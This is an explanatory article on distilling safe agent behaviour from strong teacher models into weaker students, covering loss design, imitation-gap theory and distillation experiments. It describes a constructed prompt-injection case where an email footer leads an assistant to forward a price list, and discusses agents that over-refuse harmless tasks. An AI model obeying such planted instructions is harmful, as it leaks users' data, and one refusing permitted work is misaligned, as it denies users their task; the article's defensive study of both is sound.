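# Can weaker AI agents learn safe behavior from stronger models' corrected trajectories?

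## How a weaker model is trained on a stronger model's corrected trajectories

Training on corrected trajectories is a method for making AI agents safer. A strong AI model (the teacher) writes trajectories, which are records of an agent at work, or repairs existing ones, so that the agent in them behaves well. Developers then train a weaker model (the student) to reproduce those records. It is unclear whether the student learns when a situation calls for the correction or only what the correction looks like, and the difference matters a good deal for safety.

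A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions. The model produces only text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a command to open a message, the surrounding software runs the matching tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes its next step, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or reaches its turn limit.

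The full record of such a run is a trajectory: the task, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. When a model solves a problem without tools, the record contains only its written reasoning and answer, and is usually called a trace. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) represents a trajectory as an alternating sequence E₁, A₁, E₂, A₂, …, where each E comes from the environment and each A is a step by the agent. Each A depends on the whole history before it. An agent's last message can be polite and harmless even though the agent leaked a file four steps earlier, which is why *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) locates safety failures in the trajectory rather than in the final response.

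### The email example and its correction

This constructed example is loosely based on a case in Yin and colleagues. A user asks a weak agent, working as an email assistant, to find the latest message from a supplier and put the delivery date in the team calendar. The agent opens the message, which gives the date as 14 March. Under the signature, a footer instructs automated assistants to forward the team's price list to an address outside the company. The agent forwards the price list and never updates the calendar.

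The corrected trajectory keeps the same task and message, including the footer. The agent notes that the footer came with the message and not from the user, enters 14 March in the calendar, tells the user it has done so, and sends nothing. The footer contains a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read.

The corrected agent declines one action but finishes the rest of the task. Other situations need other corrections. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) turns a single scenario into an unsafe and a safe version, and uses the data to train a model that classifies trajectories as safe or unsafe. In the safe version, the agent may refuse, verify, warn, take a safer action instead or stop the risky part.

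The most direct way for a teacher to produce a correction is to rewrite a failed run, given the task, the run and a note on what went wrong. Yin and colleagues use a similar repair prompt, but they have the failing model repair its own runs. They ask for a trajectory that ignores injected instructions, continues the legitimate task, and refuses only when the user's own request is harmful.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from good runs instead. It inserts malicious instructions at random positions in the tool outputs. The user's task stays the same, so the right next action does too. The weak agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, is then sampled three times per step. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees the sampled actions beside the right one and writes reasoning that restates the user's goal, points out the injected instruction and explains what would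 follow from each action. The resulting dataset has 3,698 trajectories with 22,339 agent steps, built from 402 user tasks and 38 malicious ones.

A teacher can also take over mid-run. Lauffer and colleagues, who train agents to fix software bugs, let the student begin, then hand the run to the teacher at a randomly chosen turn. They don't tell the teacher that another model wrote the earlier steps, and they keep the run only if the finished fix passes the project's tests. The teacher's good steps then start from a position the student got into, which a teacher alone might never have reached.

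In many of these set-ups, the teacher has information that the student lacks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), the teacher, GPT-5.2, has a full list of safety requirements in its instructions. The student trains on the resulting trajectories without the list and must infer the requirements from the teacher's behavior. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a related method in which developers extract hints from an agent's failures, give them to the teacher so it can write better trajectories, and remove the hints before training the student.

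### The fine-tuning loss and the tokens it covers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the student gives to each next token in the examples. Write x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a trajectory, p for the student's probabilities, and A for the positions of the tokens that the agent wrote. Training adjusts the student to make this quantity small:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in A

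A token adds about 0.1 to the summed loss if the student already assigns it probability 0.9, but about 4.6 if the student assigns it probability 0.01. Training therefore mostly raises the probability of tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

The restriction to A is important. As *Davinci-Tool* (2026) specifies for its own training, tool outputs stay in the text on which later tokens depend, but they drop out of the sum. In the corrected email run the division looks like this:

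| Part of the run | Source | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the user's request | Developer and user | No |
| Call that opens the message | Agent | Yes |
| Text of the message, footer included | Mail tool | No |
| Remark that the footer did not come from the user | Agent, in the teacher's words | Yes |
| Call that enters the date | Agent, in the teacher's words | Yes |
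| Confirmation from the calendar | Calendar tool | No |
| Closing report to the user | Agent, in the teacher's words | Yes |

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains that the student should not be trained to predict tool outputs, because it may then invent the contents of a page instead of opening it. The loss still falls smoothly, so developers can't detect the problem from the training curve. Verma adds that developers must convert the teacher's run into the student's own format for messages and tool calls, or the student trains on text it will never see in use.

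A corrected trajectory may still contain the student's mistaken steps as context for the correction, and training on those steps would reinforce the mistake. Lauffer and colleagues therefore compute the loss only on the teacher's part of each run.

When the teacher writes reasoning as well as an action, the loss has two terms. With H for the history, C for the reasoning and a for the action, Wang and colleagues write it as − log p(C | H) − log p(a | H, C). The first term trains the student to produce the remark about the footer, and the second trains it to make the calendar call once the remark is there. Both terms sum over tokens with equal weight, but whether the student leaks the price list may depend on the few tokens that name the tool. A student can therefore greatly reduce its loss by getting the wording right, even if it still chooses the wrong tool.

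### Why developers train weaker agents this way

The most obvious reason to move a large model's abilities into a smaller agent is cost, which *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) cites as a strong incentive. The cost adds up because an agent calls its model at every step. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that in some settings, delay or privacy rules out a large remote model and the agent has to run on the user's own device.

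A stronger model is also useful as a teacher because human-written examples of good agent behavior are scarce, and the model can write them in bulk. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, makes this case for distillation generally, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It also notes that providers of closed models often withhold the models' reasoning, so the student is trained on the teacher's actions without the reasons for them.

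Corrected trajectories are particularly useful for weak agents, which have little good behavior of their own to learn from. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, lets an agent try a task and rewards the attempts that succeed. Zhong and colleagues point out that the reward usually arrives only at the end of a long run, and that a small model exploring poorly may find few successes to learn from. If the email assistant forwards the price list in every attempt, for example, there is no safe attempt to reward. Corrected trajectories supply the missing behavior directly. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's runs and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

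### Form and judgment

Suppose the developers have trained the email assistant on thousands of corrections like the one above. Three things could have happened.

The student may have failed to reproduce the correction. It might still forward the file, garble the calendar call, or write the remark about the footer and then obey it anyway. Experiments on reasoning give some reason to expect such failures, since small students often gain less from long traces or strong teachers than from simpler data, a pattern known as the learnability gap.

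The student may instead have learned the form of the correction, which is the wording and layout of a safe action, without the judgment to take that action only when the situation calls for it. A student with only the form warns about untrusted footers whenever a message has an official-looking footer, even if the footer is a harmless legal disclaimer. It may also obey a malicious instruction it would refuse in a footer when an attacker moves it into the body of the message and phrases it as a friendly request. Yin and colleagues describe an agent that abandons the whole task of summarizing calendar invitations when it meets a harmless reminder that mentions account security. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) connects over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with "lexical overfitting", a sensitivity to certain words rather than to their meaning.

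Developers want the student to learn judgment. A student with judgment does not send the price list, however the attacker words the instruction, but does send it when the user actually asks. It also does this in its own states, meaning situations it reached through its own actions rather than those in the teacher's trajectories. For example, it may have opened the wrong message first, or attached the price list to a draft before it read the footer. A competent teacher seldom gets into such situations, so its trajectories seldom show how to recover from them.

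In Verma's account, a model learns form (valid tool calls and well-structured turns) through supervised fine-tuning, and judgment in later stages that use preferences and rewards. This is a practitioner's way of dividing the work, and it does not settle whether a model could also learn judgment from corrections.

Counting refusals will not settle it either. Take the act of forwarding the price list, and let "stop" mean withholding that act:

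| | Agent stops | Agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous state:** only the footer asks for the file | Correct | Unsafe action |
| **Harmless state:** the user asks for the file to go out | Over-refusal | Correct |

In a hypothetical test with 100 dangerous states and 100 harmless ones, an agent with judgment might stop in 90 of the dangerous states and 10 of the harmless ones. An agent that has learned to stop without learning when to do so stops at almost anything that resembles its training examples, so it might stop in 90 of each. Evaluators who test only dangerous states will give both agents the same score. Counting total stops across all 200 states does not help much, because an agent that decides by coin toss would stop about 100 times, the same as the agent with judgment.

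Signal detection theory, a statistical method that measures the ability to tell two things apart separately from the readiness to say yes, can quantify this difference. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies it to refusals of chat requests. Let H be the share of dangerous cases in which the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the tendency to refuse is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a lower c means the model refuses more readily. The agent with judgment has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. The agent with only the form has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1.3, so it refuses more readily but does not distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones.

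*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents pairs of tasks differing in a single change, which determines whether the agent should act or hold back. The agent gets credit only when it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which never exceeds 25%. For tasks that change something in the environment, the benchmark also checks the record of tool calls, because an agent might delete a file before apologizing and stopping.

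The table doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. In the email example, an agent that refuses the entire task also withholds the price list, so it falls in the correct cell of the top row even though it never entered the date. Safety labels can have the same weakness. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) labels a run safe if a detector finds no forbidden event after any action, so an agent that does nothing can be labeled safe. Evaluators therefore need to record task completion alongside the table.

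Evaluators also need to choose the states with care. If every dangerous message in the test contains the word "urgent" and no harmless one does, an agent that reacts to the word will pass. Xiao breaks this link by planting false compliance warnings where the agent has no real reason to stop, and by describing a genuine legal hold on a document in plain facts, without warning language. The student's own states are harder to cover because evaluators can't list them in advance from the teacher's trajectories. The student has to act for itself, mistakes included, before anyone can tell which cell it falls in.

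## Theory: when imitation copies an action but not the reason for it

A student model can minimize its training loss without learning when to take an action. This happens when the teacher's decision depends on something the student cannot perceive or compute. The student cannot distinguish the cases that call for the action, so it minimizes the loss by matching how often the teacher takes the action overall.

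### Averaging over states that look alike

Suppose users ask the email assistant to send files to outside companies. The teacher has a list of companies that have signed a confidentiality agreement, which the student can't see, and it stops whenever the recipient is not on the list. Suppose also that 100 of these requests look alike to the student, but 30 are dangerous because the recipient is not on the list. The teacher stops in those 30 and continues in the other 70.

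Let q be the probability that the student stops. Because the student can't tell the requests apart, q is the same for all 100, and the average loss on the decision is

−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.3, so the student learns to stop at random 30% of the time. If developers set it to always pick the most likely action, it never stops, because continuing has probability 0.7.

| Agent | Dangers missed, of 30 | Harmless runs halted, of 70 |
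|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 0 |
| Student that samples its action | 21 on average | 21 on average |
| Student that picks the likeliest action | 30 | 0 |

The sampling student has a d′ of zero because it stops equally often in dangerous and harmless states. More examples of the same kind would not help it tell these states apart, and adding dangerous examples would only make it stop more often in both. If 60 of the 100 requests were dangerous, the student would stop with probability 0.6 in every state, or always if it picked the most likely action. A developer who keeps adding refusals until the leaks disappear may therefore end up with an agent that also refuses harmless requests.

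Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. Write S for the full state, f(S) for the part the student observes, and π for a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. If the student observes o, the policy that minimizes the imitation loss is

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

This is the teacher's policy averaged over all the training states that look like o. Its difference from the teacher's own policy is called the "imitation gap". The result assumes that the student can represent any policy based on what it observes, and that training finds the minimum. It does not cover observations that never occur in training. It also does not strictly cover a student that receives all the information but is too weak to use it, though such a student has much the same problem if it processes two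 different states identically.

The average can also be far worse than the best policy available to the student. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2, so the student learns to pick among those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It never learns to open the first door because the teacher never does.

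The email assistant has a similar problem. An agent without the list should probably ask the user whether the recipient has signed an agreement. A teacher that has the list never needs to ask, so its trajectories contain no examples of asking.

### Hidden reasons that matter and hidden reasons that don't

Imitation can sometimes succeed even when the student can't see all the reasons for an expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when this is possible. In its example, a drone films a highway from above, and a student learns from the footage when a driver accelerates. The driver also reacts to the tail light of the car ahead, which the drone can't see. The paper constructs a case in which the driver always gets the full reward of 1, but a student that perfectly reproduces the driver's behavior, given what the drone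 can see, gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

Their main theorem is that imitation is guaranteed to match the expert's results if and only if the student observes some set of variables that, once held fixed, leaves no link between the expert's action and the outcome except the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the driver but didn't otherwise affect the outcome, the student could do without it. Similarly, a student loses nothing by not knowing its teacher's private reasons for how it words a warning, but it does lose something if the teacher stops because of a list the student doesn't have.

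The condition is for guaranteeing that imitation succeeds in every environment with the same causal diagram, so imitation may still succeed in a particular environment that doesn't meet the condition. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition from single decisions to runs with many decisions, which is the case that matters for agents.

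A student can sometimes recover a hidden reason from earlier parts of the run. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study a model in which each observation identifies the true state with probability 1 − δ and may mislead the student otherwise. If the state changes in a predictable way, a student that looks back L steps can get within

O(δ) + 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

of the teacher, where H is the length of the run and S is the number of possible states. For δ below 1/8, the second term shrinks as the student looks further back. If the state changes randomly, old observations go stale. Song and colleagues construct an environment in which every student's distance from the teacher is at least of order min(1, δH), however much history it uses.

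A company's confidentiality agreement does not usually change during a run, so an earlier message might reveal it. But the favorable bound assumes unlimited data and a training method that queries the teacher in states the student reaches, and plain imitation can go wrong even when the history contains the answer.

The simplest test in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) has an agent repeatedly choose among five options, one of which is right for the whole run. The expert knows which one, but the student sees only noisy feedback after each choice. In some settings, a student trained only on the expert's recorded runs picked an option at random and then repeated it indefinitely, so it was right about one time in five, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. A student whose training accounted for its past choices being its own rather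 than the expert's matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

This happens because the previous choice in the expert's runs is excellent evidence of the right option. When the student acts alone, it still treats the previous choice as evidence, even though that choice was only its own guess. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and notes that they do not arise without hidden causes. In the email example, suppose the teacher attaches a file only after checking the recipient against the list. A student that attaches a file by guesswork may then treat the attachment as a sign that the recipient is approved, and press send.

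### Choosing a teacher that the student can follow

These results suggest restricting the teacher to reasons that the student can also use. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trains language-model agents with a privileged teacher, which has information the student lacks. It analyzes a trade-off in which more information improves the teacher's performance but can make its actions harder for the student to reproduce. The paper proposes a "constrained privileged expert", whose actions stay close to ones the student could have chosen. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has a similar aim and trains teacher and student together in one model. Training rewards the teacher for completing the task and keeps its behavior close to the student's.

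Experiments outside language models offer some evidence that the choice of teacher affects how well a student learns. Weihs and colleagues varied how far teachers and students could see in a grid world, and found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. Song and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk in an environment with random motor noise. Students did better imitating some experts trained under heavier noise than the expert trained for exactly that noise level, probably because those experts acted more alike in similar states, so the students had less need to tell those states apart.

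For the email assistant, a suitably restricted teacher would ask the user about each of the 100 recipients. Seventy of these questions would be unnecessary, but a student could copy the behavior exactly and, if users answered correctly, would miss none of the 30 dangers.

The problem can arise even when the teacher and student are the same model. In on-policy self-distillation, developers give only the teacher's copy extra information, such as a reference solution. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that information specific to one problem may not transfer to a student that lacks it, and that this kind of training can suppress a model's habit of checking and correcting its own work. The second finding is worrying for safety because an agent that can't see the reason for an action needs that habit more than its teacher does.

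### Why the average loss barely shows the failure

A developer who watches the training loss would probably not notice any of this. The student that stops with probability 0.3 everywhere pays

−0.3 log 0.3 − 0.7 log 0.7 ≈ 0.611 nats

on the decision, where a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms. Suppose the decision takes one token and comes with 50 others, such as the greeting, the format of the tool call and the closing report, which the student predicts perfectly. The mean loss is then 0.611/51, or about 0.012 nats per token. A student with perfect judgment would score zero, so the entire difference between no judgment and perfect judgment is 0.012 nats per token. Small imperfections in wording could easily outweigh it: if the other 50 tokens cost 0.03 nats each, they would add 1.5 nats in total, more than twice the cost of the decision.

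This arithmetic explains why developers might miss the failure, but not why it occurs. Tokens that the student already predicts perfectly barely change its weights, so the decision token still affects training. In the look-alike case, however, training can't lower the loss below 0.611 nats. It could if the student were able to tell the states apart.

Measuring the loss only on the tool's name would not solve the problem. If the teacher writes its reasoning first, the uncertainty falls on the first word that reveals the conclusion. Once the student is given the words "this recipient has not signed", the decision to stop is easy to predict, so the loss on the tool call may be close to zero. Evaluators still need to let the student act on its own and count both kinds of error.

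### The student's own states

The third argument concerns situations that the teacher's trajectories do not contain. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bounds. Suppose that a student disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, that a run has T steps, and that each step costs at most 1. Under plain imitation,

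student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T²ε

The square arises because an early mistake can take the student to unfamiliar states, where it may go on making mistakes until the run ends. If developers instead query the teacher in states the student reaches, and the student's error rate there is ε, the bound becomes

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 4 under plain imitation, and at most 0.2 under the second method if u = 1. Lauffer and colleagues' handovers from student to teacher apply the same idea to software agents.

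The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the improvement disappears. An agent can recover from opening the wrong message, but no later step can undo the leak of a price list.

The quadratic bound is also unnecessarily pessimistic for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyzes plain imitation with the logarithmic loss used in supervised fine-tuning, assuming that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. If the total reward for a run is also bounded, and every step uses the same parameters, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the run. Under these conditions, querying the teacher during the run gives no better guarantee in general without further assumptions about the student. The argument that the student's own states pose a special problem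 therefore depends largely on the student being unable to match the teacher, because it lacks either information or capacity.

Song and colleagues' results with robots fit this explanation. Their students lacked some of the expert's information, and under plain imitation their losses grew strongly with the length of the run, even after adjusting for the average error in predicting actions. Foster and colleagues found that losses grew little with length in similar tasks where the student could represent the expert's policy.

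### Students that cannot represent the teacher

Theorists call a student misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close such a student can get. They measure the squared Hellinger distance D², a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between whole sequences from the student and from the teacher. They look for guarantees of the form

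D²(trained student, teacher) ≤ C · D²(best possible student, teacher) + sampling error

Here the best possible student is the closest one that any setting of the parameters can produce, and the sampling error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. A C of 1 would mean that training finds a student as good as that one.

For ordinary next-token training, C can grow in proportion to the sequence length H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper bound of roughly H log W/δ, where W limits how far the student can underestimate any of the teacher's probabilities and δ is the accepted chance of failure. They also prove that, in some cases, any method that fits one step at a time has a C at least proportional to H. A method that compares whole sequences keeps C constant, but it takes too much computation to use in practice. Next-token training may therefore leave a weak student much worse than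 the best student of its size.

However, the bound cannot be used to predict how a particular agent will behave without knowing the distance between the student and its teacher, and the theorems do not give that distance for a real 8-billion-parameter student. The lower bound also comes from an artificial construction in which the best student's distance from the teacher is only 2^(−H) and the student has separate parameters for each step, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every step.

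Querying the teacher may not help a student that is too small to imitate it well. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths to imitate an expert network with 64 units per layer in four simulated control tasks. Students with 64 units per layer did well with both plain imitation and DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm for querying the teacher in states the student reaches. Both methods did worse as the students' width was reduced, down to 2 units per layer.

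A third method, introduced by Viano and colleagues, worked better. It also queries the teacher in the student's states, but the student learns how valuable each action is instead of copying the teacher's exact choices. This can be much easier, since the student does not have to learn how the teacher picks among equally good actions. Viano and colleagues also prove that, if the student can represent only the teacher's values, any method that learns from recorded trajectories without querying the teacher may need a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states.

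*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the teacher's policy lies outside the set available to the student, even access to the teacher's valuation of any action does not improve the statistical guarantee. Viano and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the student can represent the teacher's valuations. For safety, the corresponding hope is that a small model can represent which actions are dangerous even if it can't reproduce a strong model's reasoning about them, but none of these theorems shows whether it can.

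### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Imitating the teacher's written reasoning can also teach the student to state facts it cannot check. For example, the teacher might write "this company has not signed an agreement" before it stops. The closest evidence on the effects of such training comes from experiments on factual questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model lowers its loss on unfamiliar examples by learning a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that fits those examples as a group and does not depend on the individual question. This is the averaging argument again, except that the model lacks knowledge of the facts instead of information about a hidden state.

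An experiment tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favored the right answer on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model drifted toward an even spread over all four letters, and the second toward an even split between B and C.

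In a second experiment, on trivia questions, one model was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another was trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly gave that reply instead. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to what it knew, and it said "I don't know" at the same rate however familiar the question was. By analogy, safety training on refusals may teach a model when to refuse or only to refuse at a fixed rate, depending on whether the refusals match a difference the model can detect.

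Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the harm from fine-tuning a model on new facts. They called a fact unknown if the base model, PaLM 2-S, never produced it in repeated sampling across ten different prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth made up of known facts it had learned. The harm was greatest when the model was trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% if training stopped early.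 Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) concludes that training targets beyond a model's knowledge reward plausible guessing over refusal, and recommends matching the targets to what the base model already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes hallucinations to new facts interfering with similar stored facts. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when a meaningless code replaced the city-like name.

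Both mechanisms may be at work. Interference explains why a model forgets what it used to know, but it does not obviously explain why Kang and colleagues' model drifted toward B and C in particular. The remedy depends on the mechanism. If the problem is guessing, developers should change the teacher's statements, but if it is interference, they could protect the model's existing knowledge, for example by freezing some of its parameters.

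### What a pretrained student may already know

The main reply to these arguments is that a student's pretraining includes a great deal of text about fraud, privacy and office work, so the student may already be able to recognize a suspicious instruction. A few demonstrations might then be enough to make it act on what it learned.

Gekhman and colleagues' results offer some support. The model learned known facts quickly, and training on them improved its answers to other questions, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use. The best single category of training examples was facts the model got right only some of the time, rather than those it knew best. The "I don't know" experiment is more directly relevant because the model learned to give that response only when it didn't know the answer, which is a condition inside the model. However, these experiments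 tested short factual answers, and recognizing a dangerous step in a long run may be harder.

The reply is strongest when nothing relevant is hidden from the student. In the original email example, the student can see that the instruction came from a footer, so the averaging argument applies only if the student is too weak to use that information. The argument does apply in the confidentiality example, because the student can't learn from pretraining which companies have signed. Having the student write its own safe examples can reduce the mismatch in knowledge, but not if developers give it the list of signatories while it writes them.

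A student may not learn the right reason for an action even when it could use that reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that imitators sometimes performed worse when given more information, because they relied on cues that correlated with the expert's actions but did not cause them. Wang and colleagues' training set draws its injected instructions from only 38 malicious tasks. A student trained on it might learn that text in a tool output has no authority over the agent, or it might learn to recognize 38 kinds of request. If both rules predict the teacher's actions equally well, the training loss does not distinguish between them.

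Additional demonstrations could distinguish the two accounts. If the reason is hidden, the student's d′ should stay near zero however many demonstrations it receives, but if the student already has the relevant knowledge, d′ should rise after a few. The test attacks must differ from those in training, because a student that had only memorized the 38 requests would also improve quickly on familiar ones.

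## Experiments that vary the student's size and the length or source of the traces

The theorems leave open how weak a real student must be before a strong teacher's traces stop helping it. Most experiments on this question use mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer without anyone judging the reasoning.

From 2016 on, several groups reported a capacity gap in earlier experiments on soft distillation, meaning that a teacher can be too strong for its student. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output, whereas a student that trains on traces sees only one text sampled from those probabilities. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) therefore argue in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that the older analyses cannot be applied to traces without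 new experiments.

### Ten students from 0.5B to 70B

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) named the learnability gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten students from two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The students ranged from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 70 billion. The training problems came from the 7,500 prompts of MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems.

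Li and colleagues ran two comparisons on each student. The first compared long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, which included reflection and backtracking, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These two teachers are the same size and come from the same family, so the comparison mostly isolates the style of reasoning. The second compared traces from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with traces from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each comparison used only problems that both of its teachers solved, which left 5,383 problems for the first and 4,539 for the second.

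A student's score P is its average accuracy on five tests: MATH's own test problems, the grade-school problems of GSM8K, two American competitions (AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), and OlympiadBench. The two gaps are then

long-trace gap = P(long traces) − P(short traces)

large-teacher gap = P(large teacher) − P(small teacher)

A negative gap means that the student did better with the simpler data.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Long-trace gap | Long-trace gap on MATH alone | Large-teacher gap |
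|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −8.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −10.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | −4.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +2.4 | +6.5 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −4.8 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
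| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +5.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +0.3 | +4.3 |

In both families, the long-trace gap is negative for students up to 3B and positive from 7B or 8B upward. But the average gives equal weight to five tests of very different sizes. MATH has 5,000 problems, while AMC has 40 and AIME has 30, so a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points. The Qwen 32B student solved nine more AIME problems and nine more AMC problems with long traces than with short ones, and those 18 problems account for 10.5 points of its 13.7-point gap. For the 7B student, two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of the 1.7-point gap, and the two kinds of trace give nearly the same score on MATH.

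Long traces lowered the Qwen 1.5B student's score by 10.7 points on MATH, or more than 500 problems, and by 7.9 points on GSM8K. Chance is very unlikely to explain drops this large. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that students of about 1B parameters did worse with long traces, but weaker evidence about the size at which long traces become better.

The evidence that small students learn less from larger teachers is also weaker than the evidence that they learn less from long traces. Five AMC problems account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the Qwen 0.5B student lost with the larger teacher. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other pairs of teachers, Gemma 2 at 9B and 27B and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B. Across all three pairs, the five students with 3B parameters or fewer scored higher with the smaller teacher in 10 of 15 comparisons, but only once by more than 2 points.

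### Knowledge, instruction training and the word "wait"

Parameter count alone does not explain the long-trace gap. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct is the same size as the general 1.5B student but has had much more training in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that its long-trace gap was considerably smaller and that it gained more from the large teacher. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's size alone whether a strong teacher will suit it. Li and colleagues conjecture that small students struggle because they know too little about the subject, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use.

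Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, generally showed larger gaps than instruct models, which have also learned to follow requests. A base model has no instruction training to forget, so long traces must harm small students in some way beyond overwriting that training.

To see what the traces changed, Li and colleagues had a trained 3B student write out a solution, then checked how highly the untrained student would have ranked each token among the possible next tokens. The tokens that rose most in rank after training were mostly matters of style, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This doesn't show whether the student learned to check its work or only picked up the style of careful reasoning. The measure detects only tokens that the untrained student ranked low, so it would miss a calculation the student could already do, and a "wait" may also introduce a real check. Experiments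 that alter the traces themselves test this more directly.

### Mix Distillation and three competition problems

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Mix Distillation, which blends easy and hard training data. Mix-Long combines one part long traces with four parts short ones, and Mix-Large combines one part traces from the large teacher with four parts from the small one. The idea is that a small student can learn some features of long reasoning if most of its training data stays close to what it would write anyway.

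The Qwen 3B student scored 45.9 on average when trained on a mix of long and short traces (Mix-Long), 43.4 with short traces only, and 40.3 with long traces only. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens with Mix-Long, 576 with short traces, and 3,385 with long ones. In one example, the student trained on long traces repeated its thoughts and never stopped, the one trained on short traces gave a wrong answer, and the one trained on the mix considered an alternative and got the problem right.

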